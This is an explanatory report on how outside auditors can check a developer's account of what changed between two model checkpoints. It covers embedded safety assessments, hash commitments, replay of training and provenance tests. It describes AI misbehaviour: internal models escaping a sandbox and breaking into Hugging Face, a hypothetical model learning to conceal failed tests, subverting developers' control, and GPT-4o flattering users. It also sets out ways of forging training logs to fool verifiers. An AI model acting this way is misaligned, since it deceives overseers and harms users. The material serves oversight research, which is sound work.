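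Sometimes outsiders examine the developer's evidence instead of the model. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become if someone fine-tuned them for harm. Few outside groups have the equipment and skills to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results and asked for criticism. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists this review among its work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), alongside a pre-release test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A developer could likewise run a comparison of M1 and M2 itself and share its methods and results. The reviewer could spot a badly designed comparison but would have no way to tell if an engineer had loaded the wrong M1.

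Apollo Research has argued for a different kind of test, in which outsiders examine checkpoints throughout a training run. *All Science Papers* calls these training-run assessments. The case for them depends on whether scheming is much easier to spot partway through training than at the end. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it is likely, and holds that even a plausible chance would justify the assessments.

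There is some evidence that testing a series of checkpoints can show whether a behaviour grew during training, which a test of the final model alone can't. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI on models taken from different stages of reinforcement learning. As training went on, the models increasingly favoured the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions. Because this was a research collaboration with the developer's own staff, it is weak evidence of the access an independent auditor would receive.

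### Two visits in 2026

In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Regulators have long worked this way in banking, nuclear power and meat production. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first such assessment at a leading AI company in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

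That visit concerned the monitors and didn't require an earlier checkpoint. But an auditor comparing M2 with M1 would also want to know how much the monitors miss, because if M2 has started to hide its mistakes while working inside the company, the change might appear in the monitoring logs. The logs can't show whether M1 did the same thing unless the company also monitored M1 on similar work.

In July and August 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents,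 which were often unreliable.

So the investigators had only records, and could not test the model or an earlier one. To find out whether the behaviour was new, they could at best have compared those records with records of a previous model. The two models would have been doing different tasks, which might explain any difference in the records.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and the company's first agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the first three, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms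 for Transluce.

| Assessor | Checkpoints | Earlier model alongside | Depth of access | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | "Selected" public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | Possible, since the selection covers public models | Own tests, training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitors, staff | OpenAI supplies the selection |
| METR | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Earlier checkpoints of the same run | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | The agreement fixes the run; METR sets priorities within it |
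| Goodfire | Not announced | Not announced | Model internals | Not announced |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Not announced | Own tests, raw chains of thought, past transcripts, some internal evaluations | OpenAI decides on requests for more |

Apollo's agreement comes closest to the hypothetical audit, because outsiders also check a developer's claims under it. Six Apollo staff were to spend four months testing four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not elicit such subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

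To test the claim about training, an evaluator would want one checkpoint from before a stage of training and one from after it, and would look for a tendency that only the later one has. OpenAI's list of what Apollo would get could include such a pair, but the list uses the word "selected", and whoever makes the selection controls which checkpoints can be compared. An evaluator given ten checkpoints from the last month of training could compare them in detail without learning what happened before that month.

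Under its terms, METR may sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, which presumably means drawing outputs from them, and may read the records of what the model did in training. OpenAI expects it to look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Each checkpoint in a run is trained from the one before it by known steps, so a series of them would show roughly when a behaviour appeared.

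For M2, though, such a run would cover only the final stage, and its earliest checkpoint would be M1 after training on the programming data. If that data taught the model to conceal failed tests, the habit would already be present at the start of the run, and an evaluator with METR's access would see no change.

Goodfire may have the most access to the models' internals. Its researchers will analyse them to monitor and debug training, and crosscoders and the Activation Difference Lens need the same kind of access. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's research staff, who will use them to improve the models. To Mowshowitz this looks like contract work. It is useful to OpenAI but would do little to help outsiders check whether the developer's account of M2 is true.

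Transluce's access runs for six weeks from early December. Its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. They may run some of their own tools on the available models and read a large number of transcripts from past training and test runs. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access, and it has accepted that it cannot publish results about internal-only models. The two organisations intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

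NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Charnock and colleagues define the standard that "employee-like" would imply, which is the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators would get any further information they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. An auditor who asked for M1 would therefore receive it or be told why not. Transluce's terms leave that decision to OpenAI, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

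### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said that OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while talks were still going on (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

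The two statements could both be accurate. Chen spoke of initial access, while Meinke spoke of the full scope. The November terms described a two-stage assessment, so OpenAI may have meant to start narrowly and widen the scope later. Whether both statements are accurate depends on what OpenAI had offered for the later stage, which neither side has published. The talks were continuing as of early December.

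Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was meant to assess and less than OpenAI had announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

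The narrower scope would limit what evaluators could learn about Apollo's four claims. Examining one part of one model's training could provide evidence on whether that part rewarded subversion, but almost none on whether models have attempted subversion while working inside the company, since that work happens outside training and may involve several models. For the claim about training as a whole, a clean result would not cover the other parts.

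A scope like this limits a comparison audit even more. The auditor of M2 might see the checkpoints from the start and end of, say, the second half of the reinforcement learning, and could compare them thoroughly. The report would be accurate about that period, but M1 would be outside the scope, so nobody could use it to support a claim that a list of the important changes from M1 to M2 is complete.

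### Four levels of assurance

The disagreement is partly about how much a reader should conclude from an audit. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels that rise as the auditor relies less on what the company says. They recommend Level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all the most capable AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They say Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

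At Level 1, an auditor with access to outputs and logits could compare the answers of M1 and M2 and run Diff Mining or logit amplification on the two models. The auditor would have to take the developer's word that the M1 behind the interface is the March model, that M2 descends from it, and that users will get the same M2. The auditor could therefore honestly sign only a statement about two interfaces that the developer had labelled M1 and M2.

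Level 2 auditors get more non-public information and are asked to confirm that the model they examined matches the one in use. This closes one of the gaps in M2's audit but helps less with M1, because the developer may have withdrawn M1 by September, leaving no model in use to compare the file with. It is easiest to establish what M1 was in March. If an auditor matched M1 to the public model then and kept a fingerprint of the file, the September auditor could check the reference model against that fingerprint.

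OpenAI's November agreements offer much of the information that Level 2 calls for, including training records and conversations with staff. The announced terms don't mention matching checkpoints to the models in use.

An auditor at Level 3 makes fewer assumptions and examines the full range of a company's relevant systems and processes. For M2, the auditor would probably trace the summer's training through the developer's records to confirm that it started from M1. An auditor at Level 4 can rule out materially significant deception by the company, so only Level 4 would fully address the possibility that the developer altered the March file to make an unwelcome trait look old.

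Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. Under that rule, the signed sentence would name the two checkpoints and expire as soon as the developer trained M2 further.

### Rules and pledges

Some laws and codes now refer to outside assessment, but the provisions on it do not entitle an auditor to an earlier checkpoint.

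The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires the developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, except on risks for which a new model qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model. The developer makes that comparison itself, and if it finds the new model similarly safe on a risk, it no longer has to bring in the outside evaluators who might have checked that finding. M2 would probably not be exempt for hacking, because it completes longer programming jobs than M1, but the developer might claim the exemption for a risk such as manipulation.

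Illinois's SB 315 goes further in requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. They must also publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the law that sets these duties. An auditor might need M1 if the developer's own framework promised to compare each model with its predecessor, but the law doesn't require that comparison. California's SB 53, from 2025, also requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

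The White House Accord sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor, but the deadline does not determine which files the auditor may open. OpenAI presents the November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the company's statement leaves out Altman's stronger pledge.

The companies' voluntary promises are broader than the laws but less definite. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Altman followed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies as committing to give evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence the companies' decisions. Elon Musk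 of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessment.

OpenAI has also published the principles it wants outside assessors to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and that the claim should state its assumptions. "The only important changes from M1 to M2 are these" could be a safety claim by that definition, and the developer would have to state the assumption that the M1 file is genuine. In the same document, OpenAI offers assessors grey-box access, but for testing whether safeguards can be bypassed. An auditor who needs logits or activations from M1 can't assume that this offer includes either.

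### What nobody outside has seen

The contracts are the largest gap. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 classify the agreement's terms as confidential. They also count unreleased versions and snapshots of a model as non-public, so an evaluator would need the company's approval to publish a comparison of M2 with an unreleased checkpoint.

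OpenAI has not announced which checkpoints it selected for Apollo, how many checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run METR may sample, or whether either group will get a previously released model in a form that paying customers can't already use. The announcements also leave unclear how far the assessors can see into the models. Goodfire's work on internals implies access to at least activations, but the published terms for the other three don't mention activations, logits or weights.

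Some of this may appear in the assessors' reports. Apollo plans two, each of which will list the questions it could not assess. Transluce has committed to saying which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. If either group asked for an earlier model to compare with a newer one, the public is most likely to learn OpenAI's answer from those reports.

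## Whether the two checkpoints are genuine

If the developer hands over the complete weights of both models, the auditor has two files of two terabytes each, labelled M1 and M2, and can run every comparison method described above. The results are reliable only if the labels are correct, and the older model's label is harder to check.

### The doctored reference

Write M1's trillion weights as one long vector w₁, and M2's as w₂. Suppose the summer's training made two changes. One of them, d, produced everything on the developer's list. The other, u, taught the model to conceal failed tests, and the developer left it off the list. Then

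w₂ = w₁ + d + u

An honest comparison gives w₂ − w₁ = d + u. The auditor may not recognise u, but it is there to find. Now suppose that the file the developer supplies as M1 already contains the undeclared change:

w₁′ = w₁ + u

w₂ − w₁′ = d

The auditor finds exactly the changes on the list and signs off. No method of comparing the two checkpoints would reveal u, because the difference between them does not contain it.

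If the undeclared training came first in the summer, w₁′ is an ordinary checkpoint on the developer's disks, and the auditor could receive it through an honest mix-up like the one with the April file. If it came last, a dishonest developer would have to build w₁′, for instance by training M1 on the undeclared material alone. That would reproduce u only roughly, and the auditor might notice the mismatch.

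A file from too early in M1's history causes the opposite error. Let w₀ be M1 before a long round of harmless training h, so that w₁ = w₀ + h. The comparison now gives

w₂ − w₀ = h + d + u

If h is ten times as long as each of d and u, and the three are at right angles to each other, u makes up about 1% of the squared length of the difference. The auditor will report large changes that were already in the March model, and may never examine u.

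Hurtado's test for removed refusals shows how much the wrong predecessor can weaken a comparison. One of the test's two signals is the share of the weight difference that lies in its largest direction. When the reference was an older relative without the true parent's instruction training, this share fell from 1.0 to 0.77, and the test still caught the edit. But that edit was concentrated in one direction, and a change spread over many directions would be easier to miss. Because a doctored reference defeated the test altogether, Hurtado concludes that the auditor needs a hash signed by the publisher or a lineage certified by hardware, and can't rely on whichever base model the uploader names.

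### Fixing M1's identity in March

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long in the case of the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. So a developer can publish the hash of M1 without revealing any weights, and anyone who later receives the file can check it. This is a hash commitment, and for a model of M1's size it would work as follows:

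1. The developer stores M1 as 512 files, or shards, of about four gigabytes each, and hashes every shard.
2. A program joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 256. It repeats this until, after nine rounds, a single hash remains. The structure is called a Merkle tree and the last hash is its root.
3. On the day of release, the developer publishes the root with M1's name, in a place where it can't later edit the entry.
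4. In September, the auditor repeats the first two steps on the supplied file and compares the roots.

For four shards, with H as the hash function and ‖ meaning "joined to", the root is

H( H( H(s₁) ‖ H(s₂) ) ‖ H( H(s₃) ‖ H(s₄) ) )

Changing one weight changes its shard's hash and every hash above it in the tree, including the root. An auditor who receives one of the 512 shards needs only nine other hashes to confirm that it belongs under the published root.

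Hashing a model takes little computation compared with training it. Hashing the 1.6-billion-parameter model GPT2-XL takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025). If that file stored four bytes per weight, hashing M1 at the same speed would take a little over two hours, and much less with many shards hashed in parallel. Sentry hashes models on graphics chips, up to 269 times faster than the processor baseline. It can also produce a separate hash for each layer. If a developer published these for both M1 and M2, outsiders could see which layers the summer's training had left unchanged, though not how much the others had changed.

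The March root exposes the doctored reference if the undeclared change came after March, because w₁ + u has a different root from w₁. A root that the developer first computes in September can only show that the file has not changed since September. A developer could also publish several roots in March and later reveal whichever file suited it, so the record has to show how many roots the developer published under M1's name.

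A matching root proves that the auditor holds the same bytes the developer hashed in March, but not that the developer ever used them to serve users. If the developer had hashed a cleaner version of the model that it never released, the September check would still succeed. The root also contains no information about how the developer trained the model.

### Signatures and public logs

A hash alone also doesn't show who published it. The developer can show this by signing the hash with a private key, which produces a digital signature that anyone with the matching public key can verify. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash, a provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a third kind covers any other property, such as a test score.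 In each case, an identified party vouches for the claim, and the reader decides whether to trust that party.

The common format is OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the format lists a hash for every file in a release and puts one signature over the whole list. Besides the weights, NVIDIA includes configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so that nobody can swap one of them unnoticed. Every model published in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried such a signature.

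Private keys can leak, and an employee with access to one could sign a file the company never approved. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a remedy in which the training program obtains a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature goes into a public transparency log, whose entries cannot be removed, and the company can watch the log for signatures it did not authorise. The idea comes from web security. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) recounts how public logs of website certificates let domain owners spot wrongly issued ones. An auditor of M2 could use such a log to see when the developer signed M1 and whether it had signed any other file under that name.

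Signing a model doesn't undo tampering that happened earlier. Google (2025) says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training system. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so it advises signing as early as possible and again on release. Gan and Ghodsi cite a real case of insider sabotage, in which an intern at ByteDance targeted the company's internal models. Somebody also has to check the signatures, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that this is still a manual step on the servers that download and run models.

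If the company serves users a compressed copy of M1, that copy has a completely different hash from the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed open models to see whether an outsider could recreate each compressed file bit for bit from the recorded inputs. None recorded enough to do so, because none described the software environment that did the rounding.

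Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they matched none of the files in Q4_K_M, a four-bit format. After they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each block of weights, seven of the eight matched. So outsiders can check the link between an original and its compressed copy if the developer records the right details. For M1, it would be simpler to publish a root for each version in March, along with the recipe that connects them. A signature on the compressed file alone would show who published it, but someone who had tampered with the file during compression could also sign it validly.

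### Replaying the summer's training

Once M1's root is settled, the auditor still has only the developer's word that M2 is M1 plus the described training. The auditor can check this directly by redoing some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) turned this approach into a protocol. The developer logs checkpoints W₀, W₁, …, W_T and lists the data used between each consecutive pair. The auditor picks a few segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint.

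The two rarely agree exactly, because graphics chips round numbers in an order that varies from run to run. The auditor therefore accepts a segment if the error is small compared with the distance the weights moved. If Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result, the test is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ] < ε

Researchers found ways to exploit that tolerance within months. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to construct false logs that pass, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) did it with a fraction of the computation. An attacker can choose a supposedly random starting point that is already close to the final weights, or add carefully designed noise to the training data so that each step moves the weights in the desired direction.

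M1's published root rules out the first trick, because the log has to begin at M1, but it doesn't rule out the second. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the result if the second succeeds. Two logs with different data lead to the same final model, so the developer appears both to have trained on a given example and not to have. The original protocol was also designed against a weaker opponent than M2's auditor may face. It was meant to stop people from claiming a model without doing the computation to train it, whereas M2's developer has already done the training and may have plenty of computing power left to fake a log.

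Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the harder goal of stopping any attacker with a feasible amount of computing power. They call a protocol that meets it a proof-of-training-data, and offer a set of tests that falls short of a full proof. The developer has to fix the random seed that determines the data order in advance, which takes away the freedom to rearrange data. The auditor also uses a quirk of training: a model briefly fits the text it has just seen better than other text. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

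memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

and look at how much it jumps from one checkpoint to the next. On GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, the jump was largest, on average, just after the model had trained on the text in question.

Comparing jumps can reveal whether the developer skipped some of the data it claims to have used. By definition, 10% of held-out texts have jumps in the bottom tenth of held-out jumps. Texts that the model trained on should fall in that range much less often. If 2% of the claimed texts do, the developer can have skipped at most about a fifth of all the claimed texts (2% divided by 10%). The tests can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute.

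For M2, the serious worry is that the developer may have added data without disclosing it. Choi and colleagues accept that their tests will almost certainly miss a false account of the data that differs from the true one in only a few examples. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Donaghy and colleagues remove the tolerance by making training exactly repeatable. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digit from a + (b + c), and different chips add long sums in different orders. They fixed the order of every operation, which slowed the computation somewhat, and trained a model of 1.61 billion parameters this way. They released the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a step on a single ordinary graphics chip or laptop and must get the same bits. No one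 person could rerun everything, so they ask many auditors to rerun different steps. M2's developer would have had to train this way from the start, because nobody can make the summer's run exactly repeatable afterward.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces a full set of checkpoints with a denser record, made after every update. The method multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of directions and hashes the much smaller result. It adds a hash of the data used, links each record to the previous one, and reruns a random selection of steps. To alter the weights without changing that summary, a developer would have to change a large number of them at once, which makes the reruns more likely to catch it. On a model of two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. An auditor can also use the record to detect undeclared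 data without learning what it was, which is close to what the auditor of M2 needs in order to check the word "only". The method's weakness is that its practical version depends on a scrambled program on the developer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or alter.

### Proofs that reveal no weights

Replay requires someone to load the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes the statement that a lineage auditor would want proved, which is that the final weights result from running a stated training program on a committed dataset, starting from weights with a stated hash. In M2's audit, the starting hash would be the March root, and M1, M2 and the data could all stay with the developer.

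The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, it needs about 250 seconds to prove one training step on a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving 10,000 such steps would take 29 days on one chip. M1 is 77 times larger than that model, and reinforcement learning on long tasks would normally change all of its weights. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods multiply the computation by about 500,000. These methods also certify a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, because they use exact arithmetic and the chips round.

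Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper design. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and architecture, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. The auditor's device hashes the traffic between machines, and the developer then proves only the steps the auditor picks. The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Neither figure comes from measurement, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, the last stage of M2's training.

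In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model's weights and then proves how well the model predicts texts the auditor chooses. This is less work than proving the training, because the number of training steps no longer matters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a proof takes 131 seconds, counting only the operations the paper covers. An auditor could request proofs for M1 and M2 and compare the scores, but neither proof would give evidence about the training that led from one model to the other.

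### AFTUNE

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system called AFTUNE for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. Those customers are in much the same position as M2's auditor. AFTUNE assumes that the company has published a hash of the starting model. It then works in this order:

1. The company divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps.
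2. During training, it hashes what passes between blocks: activations and gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust the weights) between groups of layers, and weights between groups of steps. It sends the hashes to the customer.
3. After training ends, the customer picks blocks at random.
4. An enclave, a hardware-isolated area on the company's own machines, reruns those blocks and compares the results with the record, within a small tolerance for rounding.

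The company has to commit to every block before it knows which ones the customer will check. If it has tampered with k blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of them, the chance of detection is roughly

P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

If a company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 1% of all blocks, the chance of detection is about 65%. Detection is harder when the cheating touches very few blocks. When a company altered 10% of an eight-billion-parameter model's weights at a single step, checking half of all blocks gave only a 50% chance of detection in one configuration. Checking the blocks most likely to be affected helps a great deal. Poisoned data enters at the first layers, so checking 10% of the input blocks caught a 10% rate of poisoning 97.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% when checking 20% of all blocks.

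The largest model tested was Qwen3-14B, which has about a seventieth as many weights as M2. AFTUNE lengthened its training by 11% to 28%, depending on block size, and checking one block took 30 to 122 seconds. The records took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would produce 87 to 148 terabytes.

AFTUNE would establish only part of what the auditor of M2 wants to know. In the setting Jin and colleagues describe, customers supply the training data, so they know what is in it. M2's developer chose its own data. If the dataset it had committed to contained the undeclared material, AFTUNE would correctly confirm that M2 came from M1 and that dataset, and someone would still have to read the data to find the material. The developer would also have to record the attempts that the model wrote during reinforcement learning.

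| Source | What the auditor can confirm | Reported cost | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Most of the claimed data was used, in the claimed order | From 1.3% of training compute | Up to 1 billion parameters (Pythia) |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any single step, bit for bit | Slower arithmetic; public data and checkpoints | 1.61 billion |
| Liu and Sharma | No undeclared updates, with high probability | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion |
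| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA step, without seeing the weights | About 250 seconds of proving per step | 13 billion |
| Jin and colleagues | Sampled blocks of a fine-tuning run | 11–36% more training time for language models | 14 billion |

### Tests of descent

All these methods need records that the developer kept during training. Without them, the auditor can still check whether the two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses the weights of two models to test whether their training began from separate random starting points. The test simulates many versions of each model as they might have turned out if the two were unrelated, then compares the similarity of the real pair with that of the simulated pairs. An unrelated pair would be more similar than all of 99 simulated pairs only one time in 100. The auditor can therefore set the rate of false alarms in advance,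 provided the assumptions about architecture and training hold. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models, the test found every related pair, and it still worked after one of the models had been heavily fine-tuned.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's responses to a set of prompts with those of several possible parents and of control models known to be unrelated, and measures how similar the model is to each. If a control is the most similar, the test reports no parent. Otherwise, it checks whether the best candidate's lead is too large to be chance, with a correction that keeps the total false-alarm rate across all the comparisons below a chosen level.

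Either test would expose a file from an unrelated model but not the doctored reference, because w₁ and w₁ + u are both closely related to M2. An auditor who was offered both files and chose the one closer to M2 would pick the doctored one. Its distance from M2 is the length of d, while the real M1's distance is the length of d + u, which is greater whenever d and u point in unrelated directions.

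### Gaps between checkpoints

An auditor who receives only M1 and M2 has the two ends of a long chain. Call the summer's checkpoints c₀ (which is M1), c₁, and so on up to cₙ (which is M2). The difference between the ends is a sum:

w₂ − w₁ = (c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (cₙ − cₙ₋₁)

Training changes in opposite directions partly cancel, and the net difference between M1 and M2 does not show which stage of training caused what. Suppose the developer trained the model on working cyberattacks in June, then trained it to refuse to write them in August. M1 lacked the ability to write the attacks and M2 refuses to, so their answers look alike, but a little further training might bring M2's ability back. With a checkpoint from July, the auditor could see that the ability had appeared. Otherwise, the auditor would have to find traces of June's training in M2's weights or activations.

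Replay checks have a similar weakness. *OVIG* (2026) notes that many of them reduce a whole interval to one number, the distance between the recorded endpoint and the recomputed one. A different training path to the same endpoint therefore gets a perfect score. Shorter intervals leave less room for this but require more checkpoints, and each one must include the optimiser's state so that training can resume from it. The common optimiser AdamW stores two extra numbers per weight. For a model of M1's size, each checkpoint would take at least six terabytes, and a hundred would take at least 600.

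*SciCheck* (2026), designed for scientific laboratories, avoids the need to keep every checkpoint. The researcher publishes one Merkle root for the checkpoints of each pass through the data, then keeps only the segments drawn for checking. For M2, somebody would have had to draw those segments during the summer, so the auditor would have had to start work in June.

A developer can at least make missing stages visible. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a system in which every stage, from further pretraining to deployment, writes a file naming the exact checkpoint it started from and the one it produced. An undeclared run between two declared stages would leave the later stage's input hash different from the earlier stage's output hash, unless the developer invented a record for that run.

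Undeclared data inside a declared stage would leave no mismatch, so the auditor would again have to rely on replaying samples. If the summer's log has 2,000 segments and the auditor replays 5% of them, a single falsified segment has a 5% chance of being replayed. The developer would have to falsify 14 segments before the auditor had a better than even chance of catching at least one.

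## Keeping past checkpoints

An auditor can subtract weights, replay training or check a file against its published hash only if somebody has kept the file. Once M2 has replaced M1, the developer has little commercial reason to keep M1's checkpoints.

### Why documents are not enough

A developer's documentation for M1 covers only what somebody tested in March. It might give the share of harmless medical questions that M1 refused, and an auditor with the same questions could measure M2's share. But if nobody tested in March whether M1 conceals failed programming tests, no document can show whether M2 picked up the habit over the summer. Saved outputs and logits have the same limit, since they cover only the texts that the developer chose.

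Auditors often don't know what to ask about a model until much later, sometimes because the method they need doesn't exist yet. In October 2026, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* introduced TRACE, which looks for signs that someone has fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. It scores whether the change in weights from a trusted base checkpoint to the suspect model looks more like known harmful or known harmless fine-tuning. TRACE needs no queries and no training data, but it can't work without the base checkpoint. An auditor could run it on a model from 2025 only if somebody had kept that model's base checkpoint.

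In other cases an incident raises the question. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and the new version praised whatever users told it, including plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025 and that seven further lawsuits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. To find out which update caused which behaviour, an expert would have to compare several versions of GPT-4o, which left ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI will also stop serving two dated versions to programmers on 14 January 2027.

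Public access to a model now lasts little more than a year. Anthropic shut off Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, and OpenAI plans to shut off the August 2025 version of GPT-5 after 16 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. M1 would probably still be publicly available when the auditor examined M2 in September, but probably not if a court asked the same question two years later.

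### What to keep

The weights alone don't make M1 usable. To run it in 2030 as it ran in March, and to trace its training, somebody would need:

1. The weights in the exact form that the developer served, and the uncompressed original if that was different.
2. The tokenizer. If token 5,000 stands for another word, the same weights produce nonsense.
3. The inference code and its settings, including the numerical precision, the software versions and the rule for picking each token.
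4. The system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), filters, tools and routing rules, with the dates on which each was in force.
5. A few hundred test inputs with the logits that M1 gave in March, so that an engineer can check the restored model against them.
6. For tracing the training, intermediate checkpoints with their optimiser state, the data, its order and the random seeds.

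Engineers in other fields already keep more than the model file. *Phorecaster365* (2026) describes a sales-forecasting system for drug companies that keeps each old model together with the matching data definitions and calibration, because the model file alone would not reproduce the earlier service.

*Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) measured the effect of such extra state in 263 published checkpoints from research on making models forget data. These networks rescale their activations using averages saved beside the weights. Refitting the averages while keeping every weight identical to the last bit moved one published figure by 2.47 percentage points. Large language models mostly use a kind of rescaling that stores no averages, so M1 would probably not have this problem. Its system prompt could cause a similar one, since changing the prompt changes the answers without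 changing the weights. According to the paper, only the producer can record how the saved state came about, so the developer would have to write this down in March.

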